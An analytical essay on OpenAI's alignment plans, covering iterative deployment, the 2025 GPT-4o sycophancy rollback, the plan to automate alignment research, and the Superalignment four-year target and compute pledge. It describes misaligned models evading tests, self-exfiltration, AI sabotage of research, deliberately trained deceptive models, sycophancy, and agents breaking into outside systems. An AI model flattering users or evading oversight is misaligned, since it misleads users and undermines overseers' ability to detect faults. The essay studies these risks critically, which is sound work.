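Altman had shown a draft of the essay to several outside readers, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long considered alignment extremely difficult. Soares (2023) later published his remarks next to the draft and the final text in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. In the draft, Altman hoped that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" having only one shot. Soares answered that it would not help with the one-shot problems he expected, and in the final text "avoid" had become "minimize". With this change, OpenAI accepted that some of these problems might remain. Soares judged that Altman had reworded sentences to make room for other views without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

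The second premise is weakest where a system can hide its faults. Suppose testers give a model a thousand opportunities to copy itself to an outside computer. A weak model makes no attempt because it cannot carry out such a plan. A strong, well-aligned model makes none because training has removed the tendency. But a strong, misaligned model may also make none if it can tell it is being tested. The testers record zero attempts in every case, so even after years of clean results with weak models, they could not tell which kind of strong model they had built.

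Some failures are visible but cannot be reversed. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not a model that has already copied itself to computers outside the company's control. Even if the company learned a lot from the first such failure, that would make little difference.

Soares pointed out that developers can learn without releasing anything, for example by studying a model's internal workings. He thought the models of 2023 already offered many years of such work, and that people would die if capabilities stayed as far ahead of alignment as they had been. In the final text, Altman added a sentence saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase. This partly agrees with Soares, but the essay doesn't propose a way to measure the ratio.

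Outside critics raised practical versions of these objections after the 2025 post. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes small. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would change so little from one release to the next. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that gradual release could expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers had dealt with it.

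OpenAI had answered part of this in the post. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had helped to develop. These restrictions meet much of Chaudhry's objection, because OpenAI could learn from a few hundred users without exposing hundreds of millions to the model. They answer Soares less well, because a model that hides a fault from testers may also hide it from trusted users.

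### The over-flattering GPT-4o

Seven weeks after the post, OpenAI tested its argument by releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them instead of helping them. Users reported that it praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). One user said that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted that the user was a divine messenger.

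In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how a small change in the weighting of signals can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70 percent of the total and the ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. At 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

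OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and they seemed to like the new one. This trial had the same weakness as the training, because both relied on whether users were pleased. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the trial.

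Some of the expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge its behaviour, warned that it "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

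OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to offer some users an optional early trial and said it would announce even minor updates, along with their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

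The case supports the claim that release reveals faults that testing missed. Even the small trial had produced a misleading result, and OpenAI understood its mistake only when many people used the model for their own purposes. The case also counts against Trager's hope that small changes are safe, because OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

The GPT-4o case gives much less support to the premise that researchers cannot foresee failures through theory. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had also shown in 2023 that models trained to predict human preferences often favour well-written flattery over the truth. OpenAI could have learned most of this lesson without a release, by writing a test for a known problem or listening to its testers.

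The case also doesn't show that release would expose a more dangerous failure. The flattery was so crude that users noticed it within days and posted examples. If it had been subtler, the only sign might have been more satisfied customers, which OpenAI would have counted as a success. OpenAI could also undo the release completely, because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. Restoring the old version removed the fault but didn't show how to prevent it. Sanmi Koyejo, an AI researcher at Stanford University quoted in the Georgetown brief, said that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

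### Altman's defence in November 2026

Altman still defended the approach after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations in 2026. He told the New York Times's DealBook conference on 18 November that these incidents were part of the learning process, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's report. He said facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

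This is a broader claim than the one he made in 2023. Iterative deployment lets a company choose when to release a system, to whom and with which safeguards. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so OpenAI learned from it without having chosen to expose anyone. Slower releases alone would not prevent such accidents, because a system can do damage before its developer decides whether to release it. Two days before Altman spoke, OpenAI said it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test AI models, to carry out safety evaluations of its own.

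## The plan to have AI do alignment research

Iterative deployment works only while people can recognise and repair a fault before the next system arrives. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out a three-step plan for later, when AI systems would do work too complicated for people to check. It proposes training AI systems to help with the checking and eventually to do most of the alignment research.

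### From human ratings to AI researchers

The first step is to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI had used this technique to make InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of an ordinary language model a hundred times larger. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that alignment still offered easy gains. It also admitted that InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions or gave false answers. It did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI.

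RLHF depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, so the second step is to train AI systems that help them do so, a form of scalable oversight. OpenAI mainly used recursive reward modelling. Developers train a model to help people evaluate one kind of task, use the improved evaluations to train a more capable model, and use that model to help evaluate harder tasks. OpenAI also mentioned debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people split a hard question into parts that AI assistants can handle.

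In early results from OpenAI, one model summarised the chapters of a book so that people who had not read it could judge a summary of the whole book. Another model criticised its own summaries, and people who read these criticisms found 50 percent more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in human-written summaries that were deliberately wrong but plausible. This is progress, but reviewers can still miss many flaws. If a set of summaries contains 100 flaws and unaided reviewers find 40, reviewers with this help would find 60, and training would still reward the 40 they missed.

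The third step is to train AI systems to do alignment research. OpenAI wrote that no known solution to alignment "scales indefinitely", meaning none would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was "likely very difficult". It aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it, until AI did almost all the intellectual work. In May 2023, OpenAI made an early attempt at part of this by having GPT-4 try to explain what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 does. TIME (2023) reported that the results were mixed, but GPT-4 did find a neuron that seemed to correspond to references to Canadian people and places.

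### A smaller problem to solve first

Leike had proposed the idea in March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A start-up's minimal viable product is the simplest version that works. Leike argued that a complete solution to alignment might be beyond human ability, but that people might be able to align one system well enough for it to improve on their research. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once.

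The plan leaves people with a much smaller problem than aligning superintelligence. They have to align an AI researcher that needs roughly human ability only in the fields that alignment research requires. OpenAI thought it could probably do this "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". In the same post, it wrote that aligning AGI might be so hard that all of humanity would have to work together. OpenAI was therefore pessimistic about the whole problem but optimistic about this first step, and its 2023 target of solving superintelligence alignment in four years depended on that optimism.

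Leike defended the plan in December 2022 in "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach", the opening of which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. His reasons, besides the modest goal, included that checking work is easier than producing it. He also expected language models to become capable enough for useful research, and thought his team could measure its progress and improve step by step. His last reason was that AI had developed in a favourable direction. A few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents that learned from scratch to win games, and such agents would have known little about human values. Language models learn a lot about those values from their training text.

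He also cautioned that developers must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, and cannot assume it is because the previous system was.

If the plan works, the gain could be enormous. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a later defence of the same strategy, describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers each work at ten times human speed, together doing 100,000 years of research in one year.

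Critics say this plan leaves the hard part unsolved. Michael Dickens, in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), argues that companies with such a plan are "admitting defeat", because they don't think they can solve the problem themselves and hope an untried technique will do it for them. This is partly unfair, since people often build tools for problems they cannot solve unaided. But the criticism correctly identifies that the plan makes only the humans' work easier. The AIs doing the research would still have to find out how to align superintelligence, if anyone can.

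### Checking research that may be wrong on purpose

Leike told 80,000 Hours (2023), a careers organisation with a podcast, that many tasks, including alignment research, were easier to check than to do, and that AI could therefore help a great deal. In his March post he had wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like.

A critic in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an Alignment Forum discussion of that post, replied that selecting ideas that look promising to a reviewer also selects ideas that fool them. Suppose the million ideas include 100 good ones and 1,000 bad ones that look equally good. The reviewer then has a 1 in 11 chance of choosing a good one, and another million ideas would not improve the odds. If an AI assistant helped the reviewer reject 99 percent of the convincing bad ideas, 10 would remain beside the 100 good ones, and the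 chance would rise to 91 percent. Scalable oversight could therefore make the plan work, but only if the assistant is reliable. A model trying to get a bad idea approved could design it to exploit whatever mistakes the reviewer and the assistant still made.

Leike answered that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal, good proposals from human researchers will not be adopted either. A reply in the same discussion makes the same point. He is right that having humans do the research would not avoid the problem. But reviewers have long experience of honest human mistakes, and very little of the mistakes in work that a model has optimised to impress them.

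Alignment researchers also disagree about which human work is good. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* (2023), pointed out that experts could not agree on which approaches had proved useful so far. Leike had acknowledged this disagreement about conceptual research (work on arguments and definitions) and wanted researchers to test ideas on real systems instead. Ladish objected that this would skip the problems conceptual research is meant to address, such as how to tell whether a system that behaves well is actually aligned.

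Wei Dai, a philosopher and computer scientist, raised the hardest version of this problem in *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* (2022), a LessWrong discussion of Leike's essay. Some alignment questions are philosophical, such as when an AI should defer to its user about ethics, and how it should help a user whose own values are confused. Leike conceded that he was less optimistic about these questions, because checking philosophy is often much harder than checking technical research and may not be easier than producing the philosophy. His example was a charismatic AI-written manifesto that persuades people and is very hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks required solving many new philosophical problems. Dai replied that even a few could be a big problem. He worried especially that AI philosophy would appear to work while people were accepting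 persuasive but wrong arguments.

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, distinguished between checking what a system does and checking why it does it. Suppose a model writes a sound-looking safety test. A reviewer can run the test and inspect the code, but if the model wants to avoid being caught, it may have left out the one case that would expose it. Byrnes thought that finding such motives would probably require understanding models' internal workings better than anyone did. Leike agreed that motives matter, but said the concern depends on where they come from. If they come from the reward model used in training, researchers can test that model extensively, including with examples designed to break it. If they arise in some hidden process inside the trained model, such testing is much less reassuring.

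Leike's later remarks are more cautious about checking AI's work than his 2022 essay. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on scalable oversight, he described the proposed methods as ideas and said nobody really knew how well they worked. He also wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate, so he and his colleagues had set their automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, where progress might make the vaguer problems easier to supervise. This order of work is sensible, but the 2022 plan had assumed that checking would be easy, and making it easier was now one of the plan's goals.

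People can misjudge an AI's research even when the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) therefore begins with AIs that are not trying to deceive people. It uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" for safely automating alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

### How capable the researcher has to be

OpenAI included the most serious objection to its plan in the post's list of limitations. It wrote that even the weakest models able to help with this research "might already be too dangerous" unless people had first aligned them properly. In that case, people would have to solve much of the problem before AI could help.

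Whether this is true depends on what counts as help. Leike's example of a safe and useful system was a machine that proves or disproves mathematical statements. It could work without knowledge of the outside world, though someone would still have to decide which statements mattered for alignment. Byrnes compared such help to Google Docs, which assists alignment researchers without doing their research. He welcomed tools that raised productivity by 20 percent but wouldn't call them a plan to solve alignment.

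Leike suggested asking how much dangerous reasoning a system would need to do 95 or 99 percent of the work. Such high percentages matter because the work left to people limits how much faster research can go. If AI instantly did half the work, research would go at most twice as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. At 95 percent the limit is 20 times, and at 99 percent it is 100 times. The plan looks safe when the examples are narrow tools, but the large speedups that make it attractive require a system that can do almost all of a researcher's work.

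Ladish doubted that an AI capable of nearly all alignment research could be narrow, because it would have to understand human values, the engineering of advanced AI and the behaviour of systems that work against their developers. He thought a system that could help with all of these would be very close to AGI, and that a superhuman system would follow soon after.

He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued that developers can learn from weak systems but must succeed on the "first sufficiently-critical try" with a dangerous one. Developers must train a system while it is too weak to do serious harm, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions in which it could do such harm. The argument applies to handing research over to AI, because letting a model design its successor gives it an opportunity that no earlier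 test contained, even if developers have tested it on thousands of small research tasks.

MIRI nevertheless praised OpenAI for publishing the plan. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), Rob Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan, which they called a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but wanted Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Leike welcomed the criticism and pointed readers to his December essay, though he did not expect it to persuade most of them.

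In *OpenAI's alignment plans*, a LessWrong discussion of the August post, one OpenAI employee was not sure the plan would work in the worst case and hoped for a more robust one. Another participant offered a charitable reading, in which the early AI systems doing the research need not be fully aligned because they would be too limited to be dangerous. People would use their help to solve the remaining problems before building anything stronger. This version is easier to defend, but only if the developer waits for those solutions.

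### Speeding up both kinds of research

An AI that can improve alignment techniques can probably improve AI in general. Leike had called this one of the main downsides of the idea in his March 2022 post, because most daily work in experimental alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research. By the time a system contributed much to alignment, he wrote, it might already be automating other machine learning research. But he thought this would happen anyway, so his own project might not affect the overall pace of AI progress.

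Ladish called this a strange response, since it explains why the alignment team might not be to blame for the acceleration but doesn't make the acceleration less dangerous. Suppose alignment needs another 20 years of research at the current pace, while dangerous systems are 10 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment will take two years and the dangerous systems will arrive in one. The dangerous systems still come first, and governments have nine fewer years to react. The plan helps only if AI speeds up alignment more than capabilities research, and in this example it would have to speed up alignment at least twice as much.

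Leike gave two reasons in December to think it might. He argued that progress in machine learning depended more on computing power than on research ideas, so additional researchers would add less to it, while alignment was short of talented people. Once AI could do alignment research, a company could get more of it by adding computing power, and Leike thought asking for more computing power would be much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

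That last remark is realistic about how companies work, but it also reveals a weakness. A commenter on Bensinger's post could make sense of OpenAI's plan only by assuming that the alignment team had no power over the company's other research. The commenter found no procedure for delaying the next model until researchers had aligned the current one. Without such a procedure, the company could have one copy of a new AI researcher work on alignment while another copy worked on making its successor more capable.

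*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a later preprint, concludes that automation will probably speed up capabilities much more than alignment. Soares had suggested one reason in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, which is that researchers have to understand an AI system better to direct it, and this understanding also shows them how to make it more powerful. In his view, alignment would always have to catch up. These are forecasts, and a company could prove them wrong by reserving most of its automated researchers for safety, but it would lose ground to competitors that did not.

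### Ten handovers

The plan also has to work repeatedly. The first automated researcher helps align a more capable successor, which helps align the next, until the chain reaches superintelligence. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, compared this to a game of telephone, in which a message is distorted a little each time someone passes it on.

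Suppose the chain has ten handovers, and each preserves alignment with probability 0.95. If the handovers are independent and nobody can repair a failure, the probability that alignment is preserved through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A method that looks very reliable at each step would fail overall in about four cases out of ten. To raise the overall probability above 0.95, each handover would need to succeed with probability of about 0.995.

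The result depends considerably on how many failures auditors catch. If they find and repair four out of five before the next handover, only 1 percent of handovers go wrong unnoticed, and the chain holds with a probability of about 0.90. If they catch only one in five, the probability is 0.66. Auditors are most likely to miss this many failures in the later handovers, because people have to rely more on AI to judge systems they understand less.

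Failures may also have a common cause. If every handover uses the same method, and that method either works every time or never works, the chain holds with a probability of 0.95 rather than 0.60. But auditors that relied on the same method would be of little use, because they would miss the same problems. OpenAI listed this danger among the limitations of its plan, writing that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases and vulnerabilities in the assistant.

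The comparison to telephone is imperfect in one respect, because the players cannot check the original message. Leike wrote that the most urgent task for an automated alignment researcher would be to make its successor *more* aligned than itself. One reply to Mowshowitz argued that developers could recover lost alignment as long as they could get useful work out of an imperfect system, because it would lie only about specific matters that people found hard to verify. This argument is plausible for a model with a few bad habits, but much less so for one that cares what its successor will be like, because the successor's alignment is one of the matters that people find hard to verify.

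Anthropic has written on its Alignment Science Blog that if the first highly capable AI systems that do alignment research are aligned, later alignment research will become much easier. It added that if those systems are inclined to sabotage the research, developers will at best be unable to use their best tools, and at worst will trust them and fail to notice the damage.

### "Iterate alongside us"

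Leike continued to support the plan after moving to Anthropic. In January 2026 he argued that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable, according to a summary by Scott Alexander reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike*. He reasoned that if developers could be really confident in existing systems, they could use one slightly below superintelligence to do thousands of years of research in a few months. Alexander agreed that this was the best hope. But in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, Leike said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. The good behaviour of current models is encouraging evidence about the first AI researcher but little evidence about the later handovers.

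OpenAI returned to its own version of the plan on 8 June 2026 in *Built for broad benefit*. Altman and Pachocki gave the company three main goals: to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Under the first goal, they wrote that they expected to need AIs to "iterate alongside us" for alignment research to advance far enough. They expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, together with its human researchers.

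The wording differs from that of 2022 in two ways. First, OpenAI had hoped in 2022 to hand almost all the intellectual work to AI. Altman and Pachocki describe AI systems that test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives while people set the direction, and they say that automating everything would be dangerous. This lets people notice failures, but it also limits the speed, as the human share of the work did in Leike's version. Second, OpenAI wanted a system for alignment research in 2022, while the automated AI researcher of 2026 is meant to accelerate research in general. Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, so they no longer rely on Leike's suggestion that the plan might leave that pace unchanged.

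They also proposed, as the 2022 post had not, that an international organisation make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, so that safety and alignment "can keep pace". This would address the objection that faster research leaves alignment just as far behind, if the organisation exists before the automated researcher does.

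## The 2023 target of solving superintelligence alignment in four years

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Leike and Sutskever that aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years. The target put a deadline on OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research. It is also the closest OpenAI has come to saying how many years of work it thought alignment needed, although the four-year figure depended on more than how hard the problem was.

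### An unsolved problem that OpenAI called tractable

OpenAI began by warning that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that it could arrive "this decade" even though it seemed far off. It said it had no way to control such a system or keep it from "going rogue". Because existing techniques would not scale, OpenAI said it needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs". Mowshowitz doubted the plan, but in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* he praised OpenAI for writing that the techniques "will not" scale, rather than that they might not.

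OpenAI nevertheless called the problem tractable. It gave three reasons for optimism: some ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were becoming more useful, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. These are reasons to expect progress, but they don't show how much work remained. Leike used "tractable" in the same sense when he told 80,000 Hours that a small, dedicated team could make a lot of progress in "a year or four".

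The warning about extinction is compatible with the optimism, since it describes what happens if the work fails. The need for breakthroughs is harder to reconcile with a four-year deadline. Engineers can schedule a bridge because other people have built bridges, but a discovery has no such precedent. Leike said in the same interview that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. His confidence came from the smaller task of aligning the automated researcher.

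OpenAI qualified the goal in its footnotes. It said it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, so it had chosen the harder target of aligning superintelligence rather than AGI. In another footnote, it said a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. If OpenAI did not reach "a very high level of confidence" in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately". It did not say whether such planning might include building less powerful systems.

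### The part of the problem the target covered

Leike told AXRP that the "core technical challenges" meant general methods for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. He was describing a system vastly smarter than people, perhaps also much faster, that could work with many copies of itself. Building the automated alignment researcher would not by itself meet the goal, because the researcher was only a means to it.

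The goal was much narrower than making advanced AI safe. Leike described it as aligning one AI system with one set of values. Somebody else would have to choose the values and find a fair way of drawing them from society. Governments would have to prevent misuse, and other developers would have to adopt the methods. Even complete success by the Superalignment team would not have ruled out a future Leike also described, in which AI systems are aligned with corporations whose interests differ from most people's, so that economic statistics look good while people lose out.

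OpenAI made a similar distinction in the announcement. The team would work on the machine learning challenges, and the company would consult outside experts on the social ones. OpenAI also said that managing the risks would require new institutions, which it had discussed in "Governance of superintelligence". Mowshowitz objected to calling alignment "fundamentally" a machine learning problem because he thought it drew on many disciplines, even if most of the work took place in machine learning.

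People who wanted to bet on the target soon found its wording ambiguous. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* was a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold about whether Yudkowsky would consider the goal met. One participant asked whose list of core technical challenges counted, since Yudkowsky might consider some challenges technical that OpenAI considered political. The question's creator chose Yudkowsky's list. Under OpenAI's list, the company could have met its target even if its critics said it had left out the hard part.

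### Why four years

A deadline can reflect how long the work should take or when somebody will need the result. A town that expects a flood in four years will give itself four years to build a wall, whether the wall takes two years or ten, so the deadline is very little evidence of how long the wall will take.

Leike explained the four-year target to AXRP by saying that he wanted a goal the team could achieve and a solution that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. When 80,000 Hours asked whether he expected AGI in four years, he answered that nobody knew, but that many of his colleagues thought systems could become much more capable within a few years. He called the target "a middle ground" between that uncertainty and what the team could plausibly do. On Twitter he wrote that he would "rather have alignment be solved too soon". He would therefore probably have allowed more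 than four years if rapid AI progress had not been a possibility.

His schedule for the four years gives a clearer idea of how difficult he expected the work to be. He expected that by mid-2025 the team would know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, and would have divided the problem into parts that mostly needed engineering. By mid-2026 it would have nearly finished building the automated researcher, and it would spend the last year using it to align superintelligence.

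This left, in Leike's words, "roughly two years to figure out the research problems". That was very optimistic for a field that he said in the same interview was still trying to figure out the basics. Allowing a single year for superintelligence itself makes some sense because AI would be doing the work. Leike hoped that automated researchers could eventually do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. Someone who thinks alignment needs a century of human research could accept his schedule, provided the automated researcher arrives on time and can be trusted.

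The dates also depended on how quickly AI improved. Leike's colleagues had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to help much. If models were still too weak after four years, he said, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", because superintelligence would be further away too. If AI improved faster than expected, the team would have to change its plan. Because slow progress in AI could delay the project, missing the target would not by itself show that alignment was hard.

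Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what would happen if AI became capable enough on schedule but the alignment research fell short. Leike answered that OpenAI would have to tell the public it had failed, and then find more time or change its approach. He gave 80,000 Hours a more specific answer. If capabilities were far ahead of alignment, he would want the leading laboratories to meet, put more resources into alignment and slow down capabilities. He summed up the message as "we should all chill out". This was what he thought people should argue for at that point, and OpenAI had not promised any of it in the announcement.

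### A goal and a forecast

Leike also told AXRP he was 85 percent confident that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60 percent a year earlier, but he gave no deadline. When Filan mentioned a play-money market that put the chance of success at 15 percent, Leike replied that the market was about succeeding within four years, which could be a much harder question.

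The two numbers are compatible. Someone who accepted both would think that the plan, if it worked at all, had about an 18 percent chance of working by the deadline (0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.18). The numbers come from different sources, so the result is nobody's estimate, but it shows how a person could be very confident in the plan and still expect to miss the deadline. Leike did not give a probability of meeting it.

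The goal is even less like a forecast because Sutskever helped choose it. The AI researcher Sherjil Ozair wrote that Sutskever believes every problem is solvable and keeps trying until his team has solved it. If that is accurate, Sutskever would have been willing to agree to an ambitious deadline for almost any problem he thought important. Ozair thought it was better to believe wrongly that the team could succeed in four years than to believe it impossible and not try.

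Leike said his estimate had risen to 85 percent partly because RLHF had worked far better than he expected. He reasoned that if the first serious alignment method had failed, he would have concluded that alignment was harder than he had thought, so its success should make him more hopeful.

The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how surprising the success was. Suppose a researcher initially thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If RLHF had a 90 percent chance of working on early models in the easy case and a 30 percent chance in the hard case, its success raises the probability of the easy case from 50 to 75 percent. If it had an 80 percent chance in the hard case, the probability rises only to 53 percent. Paul Christiano, who had developed RLHF for deep learning systems with Leike and others, was closer to the second view. He agreed with many of Leike's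 individual claims, but said that Leike counted as good news some results that Christiano would have strongly expected, and did not list the things that had not worked well yet.

Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, put the probability of a very bad outcome from AI between 10 and 90 percent, and Leike said he would probably give the same range. He had reservations about the question, because the answer covered so many possible futures and depended partly on his mood. The range is compatible with his 85 percent confidence in the plan, since a technical solution could come too late or developers could ignore it.

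### How anyone would know

Yudkowsky publicly asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing or moving too slowly. According to AIwire, Leike answered that the team would measure progress on each part of its research plan, see how well aligning GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed.

Mowshowitz thought that using GPT-5 as a measure could be a fatal mistake. A method might work on GPT-5 but fail on a system clever enough to get around it. A method that would eventually work might also fail on GPT-5 if the model was not yet capable enough to use it. Leike partly agreed. He told 80,000 Hours that such measures would not take the team all the way to superintelligence, and that nobody should assume models would keep getting better aligned just because GPT-4 was better aligned than GPT-3.5. Neither model had much information about its own training, and he expected different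 problems once models had it.

He also had more demanding tests in mind. One measures whether a model reports the faults it can detect. Researchers take computer programs, plant a subtle bug in some of them, and train one copy of a model to tell the good versions from the bad ones. They ask another copy to describe any faults it finds. Suppose the first copy flags 90 of 100 faulty programs, while the second describes the bug in only 60. The gap of 30 suggests that the model can detect problems it does not report, and better oversight should shrink that gap. Researchers can run this test without knowing every fault in a program, because they only need to know that one version is worse than the other.

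Filan wondered whether the first copy might just learn to spot what looks like a fault to people. Leike replied that people could check the reason the altered version was worse, which is easier than finding the fault unaided. He conceded that this would still not give certainty.

The team also planned to deliberately train some models to deceive and see whether its methods caught them. For safety, the models' hidden goal would be harmless, such as running a command that does nothing. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into a building and shake the owner's hand. It would be reassuring if a model needed a lot of help from researchers before it could fool them. But the tests would use deceptive models that the researchers had designed, and Mowshowitz worried about kinds of misalignment that nobody had anticipated.

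Leike was more worried about not knowing how aligned a system was than about failing to align it. He thought nobody would release a system that everyone agreed was misaligned. In the case he feared, a company has a system that is probably safe and could earn a billion dollars a week, but a few experts are worried. The company waits a week and then another, but the tests remain inconclusive and the pressure to release grows. He thought the solution was better measurement and independent auditors, because people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe.

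When someone on Twitter asked Leike how he would define success, he wrote that it would mean the scientific community agreeing that alignment was solved. A listener of 80,000 Hours suggested making this a rule, so that OpenAI would not release systems above a certain capability without that agreement. Leike neither accepted nor rejected the idea, but said OpenAI would have to convince scientists in the end, because he did not think the world would let it build something catastrophically dangerous.

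### Twenty percent of the compute "secured to date"

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Leike explained that this covered what OpenAI already had and everything it had ordered. Many people repeated the promise without the qualification. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the team had "20% of OpenAI's compute", which sounds like a share that would grow with the company.

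To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. OpenAI reserves a fifth of that, 20 units, for alignment in each of the four years, while its total computing power doubles every year.

| Year | Total (units) | Reserved for alignment (units) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Second | 200 | 20 | 10% |
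| Third | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Fourth | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

Over the four years, alignment receives 80 units out of 1,500, or about 5 percent. To keep its share at 20 percent, it would need 160 units in the fourth year, eight times what OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI did not say how it would divide the promised computing power between the years. An even split would not have suited the plan, because Leike expected to need the most computing power once an automated researcher existed. He said that in 2023 the team was still working out how to use its allocation wisely. If OpenAI used the reserved computers for other projects at first and gave alignment all 80 units in the fourth year, that would be 10 percent of that year's total. But it would be hard to check whether OpenAI was going to keep such a promise until it was almost due.

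80,000 Hours asked Leike a sceptical listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. Leike said that this was the wrong comparison. He said the pledge should be compared with other spending on alignment, and that it was far more than three times what OpenAI had been investing until then. He was also fairly confident that the team could get more if it had a good plan for using it.

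His comparison is the right one for judging whether researchers can run the experiments they need, but it is less suited to judging whether alignment will be ready before superintelligence, which was the reason for the deadline. Altman had written five months earlier that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. If both depend heavily on computing power, as Leike believed, that ratio is harder to increase when alignment's share of computing power shrinks.

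Leike told AXRP that the share was meant to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger share could have made people question whether the promise was realistic, since OpenAI still wanted to train leading models. He also said that the computing power was for the problem, not for his team, so other groups might use much of it to apply the team's methods on a larger scale. That is a sensible way to organise research, but it would let OpenAI count a wide range of work towards the pledge.

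### Praise, disbelief and calls for a pause

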